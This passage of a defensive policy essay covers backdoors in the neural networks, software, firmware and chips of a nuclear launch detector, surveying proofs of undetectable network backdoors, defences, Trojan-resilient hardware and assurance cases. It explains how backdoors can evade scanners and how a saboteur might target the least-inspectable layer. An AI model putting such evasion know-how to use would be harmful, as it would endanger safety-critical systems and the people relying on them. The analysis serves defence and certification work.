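| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature version | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box versions | One hidden layer of random weights | All weights | Lattice problems or sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks containing obfuscated circuits | All weights | Program obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with fully connected final layers | All weights | Sparse PCA and a noisy reference |
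| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | A conjecture |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | All weights | No unproved assumption |

A fast algorithm for lattice problems would expose Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine backdoor. It could also let outsiders find matching pairs in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, but it would not make those networks' weights easier to tell from clean ones. The sparse PCA backdoors don't depend on lattices. The lattice assumptions concern arbitrary lattices, so an attack on the specially structured lattices that many encryption schemes use to save space would not automatically break those assumptions.

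Sparse PCA hides a backdoor less securely than the signature scheme does. Choudhary and colleagues note that known methods solve it faster than a full search would, so the examiner's advantage can't shrink as quickly as cryptographers normally require. The advantage approaches zero as the network grows, but nobody can calculate it for a particular network. The theorem therefore can't assure a saboteur of escaping detection, and a certifier can't use a tiny, unknown advantage to meet a standard anywhere near one in a billion.

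An undetectable backdoor may also give its owner little extra power. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in the cosine version, outsiders who do not know the secret can efficiently find small changes to an input that fool the network more effectively than the saboteur's trigger does. Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn made this observation. Such a network is unfit for launch detection even if nobody sabotaged it, and a certifier could discover that by searching for such changes.

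The theorems apply only to backdoors built in particular ways, so they don't guarantee that a backdoor planted by ordinary data poisoning will escape detection. None covers a launch detector whose layers were all trained from random starting weights by the standard method of repeatedly adjusting every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training. A certifier can therefore refuse networks with frozen random layers or unexplained noise, but can't conclude that the rest are safe.

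### When the examiner has the suspicious input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) reached a more hopeful result in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* by changing the defender's task. Their defender sees the network and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger.

The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of ordinary inputs. The referee then draws a trigger at random from that distribution. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean function on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger.

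A defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a family of functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is a million, this condition holds when the backdoor changes far fewer than one ordinary input in a million. A backdoor that responds to one random 64-bit code easily meets it.

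The defender runs the suspect function on a sample of ordinary inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones. The defender then uses the answers to learn a new function of the same family, which predicts the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably a trigger.

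The result depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose it, nothing would distinguish the backdoored function from the clean one, since each would be a copy of the other with one answer changed. A real launch picture drawn at random fits this assumption, but a picture to which the saboteur has added a small pattern does not, because it isn't an ordinary input.

If a fast algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, a fast defence exists for that family. Some families, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input went through unusually many of them.

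For programs in general, however, Christiano and colleagues proved that no fast defence exists if obfuscation is possible. In their proof, the attacker starts with a program whose yes-or-no answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker reverses the answer to one input and obfuscates the program. A defender who has the program and that input can't tell whether the answer was reversed, because either answer would look random. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast defence exists for small programs whose steps can run mostly in parallel.

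## Using a component that cannot be cleared

A certifier will often finish an inspection without knowing whether the part has a backdoor. A server processor is too large to photograph, nobody outside its maker can read its microcode, and no efficient scan can detect some neural network backdoors. The owner can refuse such a part or, if nothing else will do the job, use mitigation, which means making a backdoor harmless whether or not anyone has found it.

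### Correcting a network's answers

Two of the cryptographers who proved that backdoors can be undetectable have since studied how to neutralise them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare neutralising a backdoor without detecting it to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method relies on the saboteur having to make the network right on nearly all ordinary inputs, since the buyer would otherwise reject it. If the defender queries the network on random inputs, nearly all the answers will therefore be correct. The defender has to choose random inputs whose answers can be combined to give the answer for the input that matters.

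Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b, each between 0 and 10, and the right answer is always 3a + 2b + 10. The defender knows that the rule has this general form (a linear function) but not the three numbers in it. At the input (4, 4) the right answer is 30, but a saboteur has made the network answer 0. The defender does the following:

1. Pick a random point, say (6, 5), and run the network on it. The answer is 38.
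2. Pick a second point on the straight line from (4, 4) through (6, 5), say (8, 6). The answer is 46.
3. Follow the line back to (4, 4). The answer rose by 8 between the two points, and (4, 4) lies one equal step before (6, 5), so its answer should be 38 − 8 = 30.
4. Repeat with many other random pairs and take the median of the results.

Now and then a pair will include another doctored input and give nonsense, but the median ignores a minority of bad results.

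When an input consists of many numbers, nearly all possible inputs lie far from (4, 4) or any other given point. If the defender picked the second point evenly along the line, it would land close to the suspicious input too often, and a saboteur can corrupt that small neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the network's accuracy. The defender therefore draws the point's distance r from the suspicious input with a density proportional to r^(n − 1), where n is the number of input numbers, so that each point on its own is spread evenly over all possible inputs. Randomised smoothing, a common defence that averages the network's answers to slightly altered copies of the input, fails because all the copies lie within the neighbourhood that a saboteur can corrupt.

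The researchers prove that the corrected answer is good at every input, including one the saboteur chose, under three conditions:

- Ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a known region without holes or dents.
- The right answers follow a linear function, within a small tolerance, on at least 99 per cent of inputs.
- The network's answers match the right ones, within the same tolerance, on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

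The defender can check the last condition with random labelled examples. The other two are assumptions about the world, which the saboteur doesn't control.

The tolerance is the main drawback. To guarantee a corrected answer within a given margin, the network's ordinary answers must be accurate to that margin divided by 20n, where n is the number of inputs. That is 40 times finer than the margin for two inputs and 15,680 times finer for a 784-pixel picture. The saboteur can still choose where the answer falls within the margin. The published procedure also has to run the network thousands of times for each answer.

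The method also works for curved functions, but it needs more points on each line and a much tighter tolerance. For some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees, the defender can build a new, clean model. The defender uses the suspect network to find which combinations of inputs matter, then uses fresh labelled data to measure how much each one counts. But if the right answers follow no pattern, the paper shows that cleaning a model takes about as much data as training a new one.

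A launch detector doesn't meet the conditions. Real infrared pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. A random arrangement outside that fraction looks like static, and the network's answer on it means nothing. If a linear rule could recognise launches, the job wouldn't need a neural network. The method would suit a model that calculates a simple score from a few readings, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

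### Repairing the weights

The TrojAI programme, which ran the largest public tests of backdoor scanners, extended its work to mitigation in 2022. Its teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before the network processed them, and repairing the network. Reese and colleagues conclude that these methods can reduce the threat, but that even when a scan has found a backdoor, nobody knows how to remove it completely without damaging normal performance. This means the defender can't be certain that a repaired network is clean.

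A certifier who finds a trigger should therefore prefer a new network from a different supplier over a repaired one. For networks already in service, Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including checking where the model and its data came from, filtering inputs and continuously monitoring for odd behaviour.

### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

A state that has only an outdated chip factory of its own can use it to make a small chip that checks a fast one built elsewhere. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) describes a design for such a pair. The fast, untrusted chip returns each result with a proof that the result is correct, and the small, trusted chip can check the proof with less work than repeating the calculation.

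The proof works like a cross-examination. Suppose the trusted chip needs the sum of g(a, b) = 2a + b + 3ab over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1, which is 9.

1. The untrusted chip claims 9 and sends the formula 7a + 1, which should be g with the two values of b already added up. The trusted chip puts in a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The trusted chip picks a random value for a, say 5, for which the formula gives 36. The untrusted chip now sends g(5, b) = 10 + 16b. Putting in b = 0 and b = 1 gives 10 + 26 = 36.
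3. The trusted chip picks a random value for b, say 7, for which the formula gives 122. It then works out g(5, 7) itself and also gets 122, so it accepts.

If the untrusted chip had reported 10, it would have had to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a check at a random point would almost certainly expose the false formula. The trusted chip calculated g once instead of four times, and with 20 variables it would still calculate g once, instead of about a million times.

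In the real design, the calculation has layers of additions and multiplications, and the chips repeat this exchange for each layer, working back from the outputs to the inputs. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than one in a million billion by Wahby and colleagues' formula, for 20 layers of about 16,000 operations each and random numbers below 2^61. That limit applies to every run, even when an enemy sends a secret trigger, and however much computing power the saboteur has.

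In simulations of a trusted 350 nm chip checking an untrusted 7 nm one, the pair outperformed the trusted chip working alone by a factor of two or three at best. This happened only when the untrusted chip was more than a decade more advanced and the calculation involved tens of thousands of operations. Even then, the pair used orders of magnitude more resources than the untrusted chip running unchecked. The trusted chip also consumes secret data that must be prepared in advance. At 10,000 calculations a second, it would use 10 terabytes of this data a day.

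The untrusted chip must have no connection to anything except its checker, which may require separate power supplies and shielding. It can still stop the system by returning bad proofs, so this design protects the "never" half of the always/never rule better than the "always" half. The design works well for heavy arithmetic but poorly for comparisons, which make up much of a message checker's work. A terminal that handles a few messages a minute could run the whole check on the trusted chip. If the untrusted chip runs a neural network, a valid proof shows only that the chip ran the network correctly, including any backdoor in the weights.

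### Hiding the trigger from the chip

Testing fails against a backdoor triggered by a secret code because the enemy chooses the chip's inputs in service. *Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) presents a method called testing amplification that takes this choice away.

A small trusted chip, the master, stands between the outside world and the untrusted chips and splits every input into random-looking pieces. To split the code 1011, it might draw 0110 and 1100 at random and then calculate the third piece, 0001, so that all three give 1011 when added bit by bit without carrying. Three untrusted chips work on the pieces together, and the master combines their results. No untrusted chip receives the code itself, so an enemy can't use the code as a trigger.

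A Trojan could still count calculations and fail only after, say, the first million. The tester therefore runs each group of three chips a random number of times, from 1 to t, and the owner then uses the group only n times, where n is much smaller than t. The saboteur has to set the counter before the random number is chosen, so the chance that it triggers a failure during those n uses is at most n/t.

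The master also takes a majority vote among several such groups, each tested a different number of times. With λ groups, the chance that the system ever gives a wrong output is at most

(4n/t)^⌈λ/2⌉,

where ⌈λ/2⌉ is half of λ, rounded up.

A terminal that processes one 128-bit block a minute handles about 526,000 a year. If the tester runs each group on up to 1,000 times that many blocks, 4n/t is 0.004. With seven groups the bound is 0.004^4, about one in four billion for the whole year. The bound relies on random splitting to make the test inputs resemble the enemy's, and on random test lengths to keep the failures of separate copies independent. Ordinary testing does neither, so it couldn't support such a figure.

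In *Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers* (2018), Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues built one group from commercial configurable chips and used it for AES encryption. It ran at 2.3 megabits a second, and at that speed testing one group for the terminal above would take at most about eight hours. They estimated that a faster version with 13 groups would cost $640 and need a week of testing. It could then encrypt a gigabit of data with at most a 2^−89 chance of error. One manufacturer could make all the untrusted chips without weakening the guarantee.

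The master needs only a few hundred gates, about a tenth as many as the smallest published AES circuits. An inspector could photograph all of it and compare the images with a clean design file.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The Trojan receives its trigger and does its damage only through the chip's normal inputs and outputs. A Trojan that responds to a radio signal or to the chip's age falls outside the proof.
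- The master and the tester are honest.
- The chips can't tell a test from real use.
- The owner stops after n uses.

The untrusted chips also have to follow a special design, so the method can't be used with a commercial processor the owner has already bought. But the system produces correct outputs as well as rejecting wrong ones, so it also protects against a Trojan designed to block messages.

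### Voting among three suppliers

Voting also works with ordinary parts. The owner buys the same function from three suppliers and accepts any answer that at least two of them give. If each part gives a wrong answer with probability p, and the parts fail independently, the vote goes wrong with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If three parts each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a million. But if one in ten of each part's failures has a cause that affects all three, the vote fails about once in 10,000, or 34 times as often.

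In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Each version had to pass 200 typical inputs before the researchers ran it on a million more. Each was very reliable on its own, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, since programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same hard cases.

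Cost used to limit this method, since three versions of a program cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with many programs written to one specification. But versions written by the same model are likely to share its mistakes, and a saboteur who had tampered with the model could put the same backdoor into all of them.

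Sabotage makes the choice of voting rule more important, because a rule that makes it harder to forge an approval makes it easier to block a genuine order. Suppose each of three message checkers has a 1 per cent chance of being under an enemy's control, independently of the others:

| Rule for approving an order | Chance that the enemy can forge an approval | Chance that the enemy can block a genuine order |
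|---|---|---|
| All three must approve | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Two of three must approve | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Any one may approve | 3% | 0.0001% |

The 1 per cent figure and the assumption of independence are both guesses, and a saboteur who knows the rule will concentrate on two of the suppliers. Wahby and colleagues warn that chip factories might collude, since there were only 13 top-end factories in 2016, in five countries. Even honest suppliers may use the same factory, circuit blocks or compiler, and a backdoor in any of those could reach all three parts.

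Voting also does not prevent leaks. If all three parts hold the same encryption key, any one of them can leak it, so buying from three suppliers raises the chance of a leak from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. The device that counts the votes is another single point of failure, so it has to be simple enough to inspect.

### Limiting what the component can reach

Instead of trying to correct the component's output, the owner can restrict what the component is connected to and what depends on it.

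A one-way link carries data in one direction only, for example through an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other. If a launch detector receives pictures through such a link and has no other outside connection, a backdoor in the detector can't send secrets out, but it can still receive a trigger hidden in a picture. The sender also never learns whether a message arrived, which makes one-way links a poor choice for launch orders, which need confirmation. Sending everything three times reduces accidental losses, but an enemy who jams the link will block all three copies.

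The owner can also keep the component disconnected from the equipment that releases weapons. A sabotaged detector could then mislead people but not launch anything. This adds delay, because a person has to relay the detector's findings. The certifier also has to look for accidental connections, such as a shared server or a management controller that can switch to the main network port.

Older hardware may predate any plan to sabotage it. Wahby and colleagues suggest that the trusted chip in their design could be a processor made before Trojans became a concern. Older chips also have larger circuits, which are easier to photograph, as the microscope trial on four generations of chip showed. But by Wahby and colleagues' figures, one multiplication of the kind their design uses takes about 1,000 times as much energy and 11 times as long on an older 350 nm chip as on a 45 nm one. That would be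 acceptable for a message checker but not for a large neural network. Old parts are also scarce, and the brokers who sell them are a common source of counterfeits.

The most familiar limit on such a component is to require a person to act before anything irreversible happens, as American law and weapon rules already do in various forms. Its value depends on what the person can see besides the component's output. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger and because ground radars had not confirmed it. A saboteur could make the system report a more plausible number of missiles and try to corrupt the radar processing as well.

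Operators also have good reason to trust a backdoored detector. If it has been right 10,000 times in a row, its error rate is probably no more than 0.03 per cent by the 3/n rule, and an operator with ten minutes to decide could reasonably rely on it. But that record is no evidence of how the detector will respond to a picture that contains the trigger.

Human review is weakest when the detector reports nothing. An operator can question a false alarm, but if the backdoor erases a real launch, the screen looks the same as on any quiet day. To give the operator a chance of noticing, the owner has to show the readings from each kind of sensor separately, using software and processors that don't come from the same source. The owner then has to pay for a second system and train people to interpret raw data. Operators would also see more disagreements between the displays, most of them harmless,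 and would have to resolve them within minutes.

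## Adding up the checks for one system

Suppose a defence ministry wants to use a classifier that a company trained to find possible missile launches in satellite pictures. The classifier runs on a bought server and flags suspicious pictures for human analysts. The ministry's certifier has run every practical check and found no sign of a backdoor.

### Five layers, five clean results

A backdoor in any of these layers could make the system hide a launch:

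| Layer | Check available | What a pass shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | Scans for planted triggers | The network has no trigger of a kind the scanners can find | The saboteur did not design the trigger to evade them |
| Operating system and detection program | Source review and independent rebuilds | The machine code matches source that reviewers have read | Reviewers would recognise a backdoor |
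| Compiler | Diverse double-compiling | The compiler matches its own source | The second compiler does not contain the same backdoor |
| Firmware and microcode | Comparison with the maker's files | Nobody changed the readable code after it left the maker | The maker's files and the unreadable code are clean |
| Processor and other chips | Electrical tests and infrared photographs | The chips are the right model, with no large additions | The original design is clean and nobody made a small change |

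The inputs in the next table are illustrative guesses. The table also assumes that no check ever flags a clean layer.

| Layer | Assumed chance of a backdoor beforehand | Assumed miss probability | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 1% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Operating system and detection program | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Compiler | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Firmware and microcode | 1% | 80% | 0.80% |
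| Processor and other chips | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |
| At least one layer | 4.9% | | 2.1% |

For the classifier, the calculation is (0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99) = 0.30 per cent. If the layers are independent, the chance that all five are clean is the product of their separate chances, or 97.9 per cent, which leaves a 2.1 per cent chance of at least one backdoor. The five clean results have cut the risk by little more than half, and about four-fifths of the remaining risk is in the firmware and the chips.

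A saboteur needs only one undetected backdoor, so multiplying the five miss probabilities understates the risk. The product, about one in 2,300, is the chance of missing five backdoors at once.

### A backup with the same processor

For this one system, it hardly matters whether the layers are independent. The five remaining doubts combine to 2.11 per cent if they are, and cannot exceed their sum, 2.13 per cent, however the layers are related.

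Independence matters much more if the ministry buys a second detector as a backup, so that a launch goes unnoticed only if both systems contain a backdoor. If the two systems are independent and equally well checked, the chance that both contain one is 2.1 per cent squared, or about 0.045 per cent. But if both servers use the same model of processor, and the 0.9 per cent doubt about the chips is a doubt about that model, the chance is about 0.92 per cent, 20 times higher, because the second system does almost nothing to reduce the doubt about the chips.

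### An adversary who picks the layer

The table divides the probability of a backdoor evenly among the layers, but a saboteur who knew the certifier's methods would not choose a layer at random. If the whole 4.9 per cent lies in the chips, a clean inspection lowers it only to 4.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if it lies in the compiler.

A saboteur also has to consider how hard each attack would be. Altering a processor's design unnoticed may take several people inside a chip company, while altering a controller's firmware may take one employee with access to the signing key. So firmware could be the more attractive target, even though the certifier's check on it is slightly better.

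In *Supply Chain Risk Management*, a Sandia paper on nuclear power plants, McCrory, Kao and Blair recommend estimating how difficult each attack would be instead of how likely it is, because defenders know more about their own systems than about an enemy's plans. The method scores each attack on 12 scales, including the tools and insider help it needs. McCrory and colleagues also warn that an attacker could corrupt the test program so that altered parts pass. If that had happened to all five checks, their clean results would leave the suspicion at 4.9 per cent.

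The US National Security Agency uses a similar idea for custom chips. Its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) defines three levels of assurance by the attacks a system must withstand. Level 1 covers attacks that need one easy point of access and up to six person-years of work. Level 2 goes up to 50 person-years, and level 3 includes attacks that a foreign government has made a national priority. Level 3 is for systems whose failure could threaten the existence of the United States, so a launch detector would probably belong there.

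### Correct software on a doubtful server

By the table's figures, the chance that the programs or the compiler contain a backdoor is 0.12 per cent. But the ministry needs to know what the software will do when it runs, which also depends on the firmware and the chips. The chance that a backdoor affects the running software is therefore 15 times higher, at 1.8 per cent. Even if engineers could prove that the programs and compiler were free of backdoors, the total for the whole system would fall only from 2.1 to 2.0 per cent.

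The NSA's rule is that no networked component should have a lower level of assurance than another component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. The agency gives the example of a part that manages power distribution, which may seem minor but might let an adversary who controlled it cause a catastrophe. On a server, the rule would require the same level of assurance for the management controller as for the main processor, since some controllers can read and write the server's memory.

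### Updates and repairs

McCrory and colleagues point out that a firmware update can compromise a seemingly secure component overnight. Suppose the server receives four updates a year for ten years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of carrying a backdoor, and the check still misses 80 per cent of backdoors. The updates would then add a risk of about 3 per cent, more than the 2.1 per cent that remained after the original inspection.

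Refusing updates also leaves known flaws unfixed. Borja and Ramana, researchers at the University of British Columbia, note that American crews need approval from higher authority to do maintenance on nuclear missiles, and that command systems probably have similar constraints. Known flaws are therefore likely to last longer in command systems than in ordinary computers.

Repairs and retraining also require new checks. A vendor's technician may work on the server while supervised by an escort who doesn't know the system well enough to notice tampering. A replacement circuit board needs the same checks as the original. If the company retrains the classifier, the new weights need a new scan.

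### Writing the argument down

Engineers can organise these checks as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system meets a stated claim, with evidence for each part. Assurance cases grew out of the safety cases of the 1970s. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

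For the launch detector, the main claim might be that no outsider can make the system hide or invent a launch. The five smaller claims would be that each layer is free of backdoors. Bloomfield and Rushby would also want evidence that a backdoor could be only in these five layers. But the table leaves out the power supply, the network card and the screens the analysts use, which could also contain backdoors.

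They also want to know whether each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss compares P(e | c), the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, with P(e | not c), the chance of seeing it if the claim is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)).

A score of 1 means the evidence is decisive, and 0 means it is useless. When an inspection that never raises false alarms finds nothing, P(e | c) is 1 and P(e | not c) is the miss probability. The compiler check scores 0.96, the classifier scan 0.54, the firmware comparison 0.11 and the chip inspection 0.05. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers, but either would show that the five passes are not equally strong evidence.

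A reviewer then looks for defeaters, Bloomfield and Rushby's term for reasons to doubt the argument. One suggestion is to build a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite claim. Someone on the certifier's staff would make the strongest argument they can that the detector contains a backdoor.

Some engineers measure confidence by counting how many doubts they have settled. If a team lists 20 and settles 19, it reports 19|20. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this method doesn't define how much each settled doubt should increase confidence. The launch detector would get the same score whether the remaining doubt was about a blurred photograph or the entire processor.

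*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In its example, lower confidence in a single assumption reduced confidence in the main claim. A certifier could use this method to record the judgement about the chips as mostly uncertainty, which is more honest than the 1 per cent guess in the table.

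### Who signs for the rest

An assurance case can describe the remaining doubt, but a person has to decide whether to accept it. At the Pentagon, the official who approves each stage of a programme also sets its level of assurance. The Department of Defense's *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks* (2024) requires programmes to document the risks they accept. The systems it names include nuclear command and the infrared satellites that watch for launches, and it also covers spare parts.

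If a programme can't get a custom chip from an accredited supplier, the head of the military department or agency has to approve the purchase. That rule doesn't apply to off-the-shelf processors like the one in the launch detector's server.

In Britain's defence ministry, only designated "duty holders" may accept a risk. They must judge that it is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing it against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) describes this approach. The American panel that conducted the review knew of no American defence programme that had made chips with the aim of reducing risk regardless of cost.

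Whoever signs for the launch detector should know that the 2.1 per cent figure depends on guesses and would be about twice as high if the saboteur had chosen the chips.

### Keeping commercial parts out

Some critics doubt that complex commercial parts belong in nuclear systems at all. Borja and Ramana write that hidden features are "almost impossible to detect" once someone has built them into a component. *The Big Hack's Nuclear Implications*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, argues that governments should assume their nuclear weapons systems may already be compromised and urges them to consider "non-digital, non-hackable systems". Both sources give reasons to ban complex commercial parts completely, though neither proposes doing so.

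The worked example supports them, since most of the remaining risk is in layers the certifier can barely inspect. Better scans and software proofs would hardly change the total risk. Keeping the server out would remove those layers, whatever the adversary had planned.

But the ministry would still need something to search the pictures, and a non-digital system could not do the classifier's job. A custom chip would still depend on commercial design software and purchased circuit blocks. Old equipment can also be dangerous. On 3 June 1980, a failed computer chip caused screens at an American command post to show incoming Soviet missiles. Crews prepared bombers and missiles for launch before officers noticed that the number of incoming missiles on the screens was changing wildly.

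NTI also relied partly on a Bloomberg report that Chinese agents had tampered with server hardware. The American companies involved strongly denied the report, but NTI's general argument doesn't depend on it. NTI has more recently called on every nuclear-armed country to carry out a new kind of fail-safe review that takes AI into account.

A narrower version of this position is easier to defend. A state could keep commercial parts out of the equipment that authenticates orders or releases weapons, where a small custom device is enough, and allow them in systems that only advise people. The Air Force's software criteria already come close to this rule. But the rule would allow the launch detector, even though analysts might never look at an image it didn't flag.

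### Managing the risk with evidence

The Pentagon believes it can't avoid commercial parts and should collect enough evidence to manage the risk. It started by trusting selected factories. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 and later signed a ten-year contract with IBM. The programme relies on accredited facilities and staff with security clearances.

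A newer approach, called quantifiable assurance, relies on data that modern factories already record. For example, an unexplained delay in processing a batch might have given somebody a chance to tamper with it. In 2022 a congressional committee said this approach was more viable in the long run than dedicated trusted factories. The Pentagon had said it couldn't plan a transition until someone proved the new method protected chips at least as well as the old one. The committee worried that this demand was an "insurmountable hurdle" and ordered an independent review.

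Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, assembled 27 experts for the review. In August 2023 they concluded that assurance "cannot be measured or quantified", although engineers can evaluate it using evidence and analysis. They considered "quantifiable assurance" a misnomer, but thought the method promising and recommended using it alongside trusted factories. Their best argument was that most chips in American defence systems are off-the-shelf products and the Pentagon can't afford dedicated factories. They also pointed out that the Trusted Foundry programme mainly protects secrets, and relies on the factory's normal practices to prevent tampering without checking that they do.

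The panel rated making the masks and wafers as the least vulnerable stage of an advanced chip's life. The riskiest stages included design, packaging, testing and configuration. Cutting chips open mainly detects changes made at the factory, so a certifier who does this is mostly checking the stage the panel considered least vulnerable.

The method's main weakness for the launch detector is that its trials left out off-the-shelf parts. The pilot covered three custom chips at the lowest level of assurance. It found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data, but it treated all threats as equally serious. The panel said officials still needed guidance on how much risk to tolerate.

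The Department of Defense's current policy, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), sets no numerical threshold. It lets programmes choose among accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance" and other risk-based methods that the head of the department or agency has approved. Yet it defines trusted microelectronics as parts that the department can trust to be free of exploitable vulnerabilities throughout the system's life, and no evidence about a commercial processor could firmly establish that.

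Official guidance is also incomplete. In 2022 the NSA expected to publish guides to off-the-shelf parts at all three levels, but its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists no such guides. In August 2026 the agency published its first guide to fixed-function custom chips, for level 1 only. According to the chip company Rambus, this guide is the first of three and doesn't cover the firmware or software that runs on the chip.

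### Certifying products for many buyers

In *Securing Critical Supply Chains*, Stockton (2018), a former US assistant secretary of defense, supported a formal certification scheme for hardware and software in electricity grids and other infrastructure. Operators had no common process for certifying that products were even minimally free of malicious code. Industry would run the scheme with help from several governments. It would have a basic level and a stricter "prime" level, and certificates would expire so that products would need new checks as threats changed.

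The best argument for it is that thousands of customers could share the cost, and their combined orders would give suppliers a reason to cooperate. One buyer can't afford to examine every product and can't persuade every supplier to open its files. For a nuclear programme, this might be the only way to get access to a server maker's firmware or design records. Expiry dates would also deal with updates better than a single inspection does, provided that someone also checked each update between inspections.

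But pooling the work creates a valuable target. Stockton expected adversaries to try to infiltrate certification schemes, and noted that Huawei already belonged to two organisations that ran supply-chain security programmes. A saboteur could also learn from published tests what to avoid. And if many systems relied on the same certified product, one missed backdoor would affect them all. A nuclear programme could use certification to reject poor products, but would still need to run its own secret tests on those that passed.
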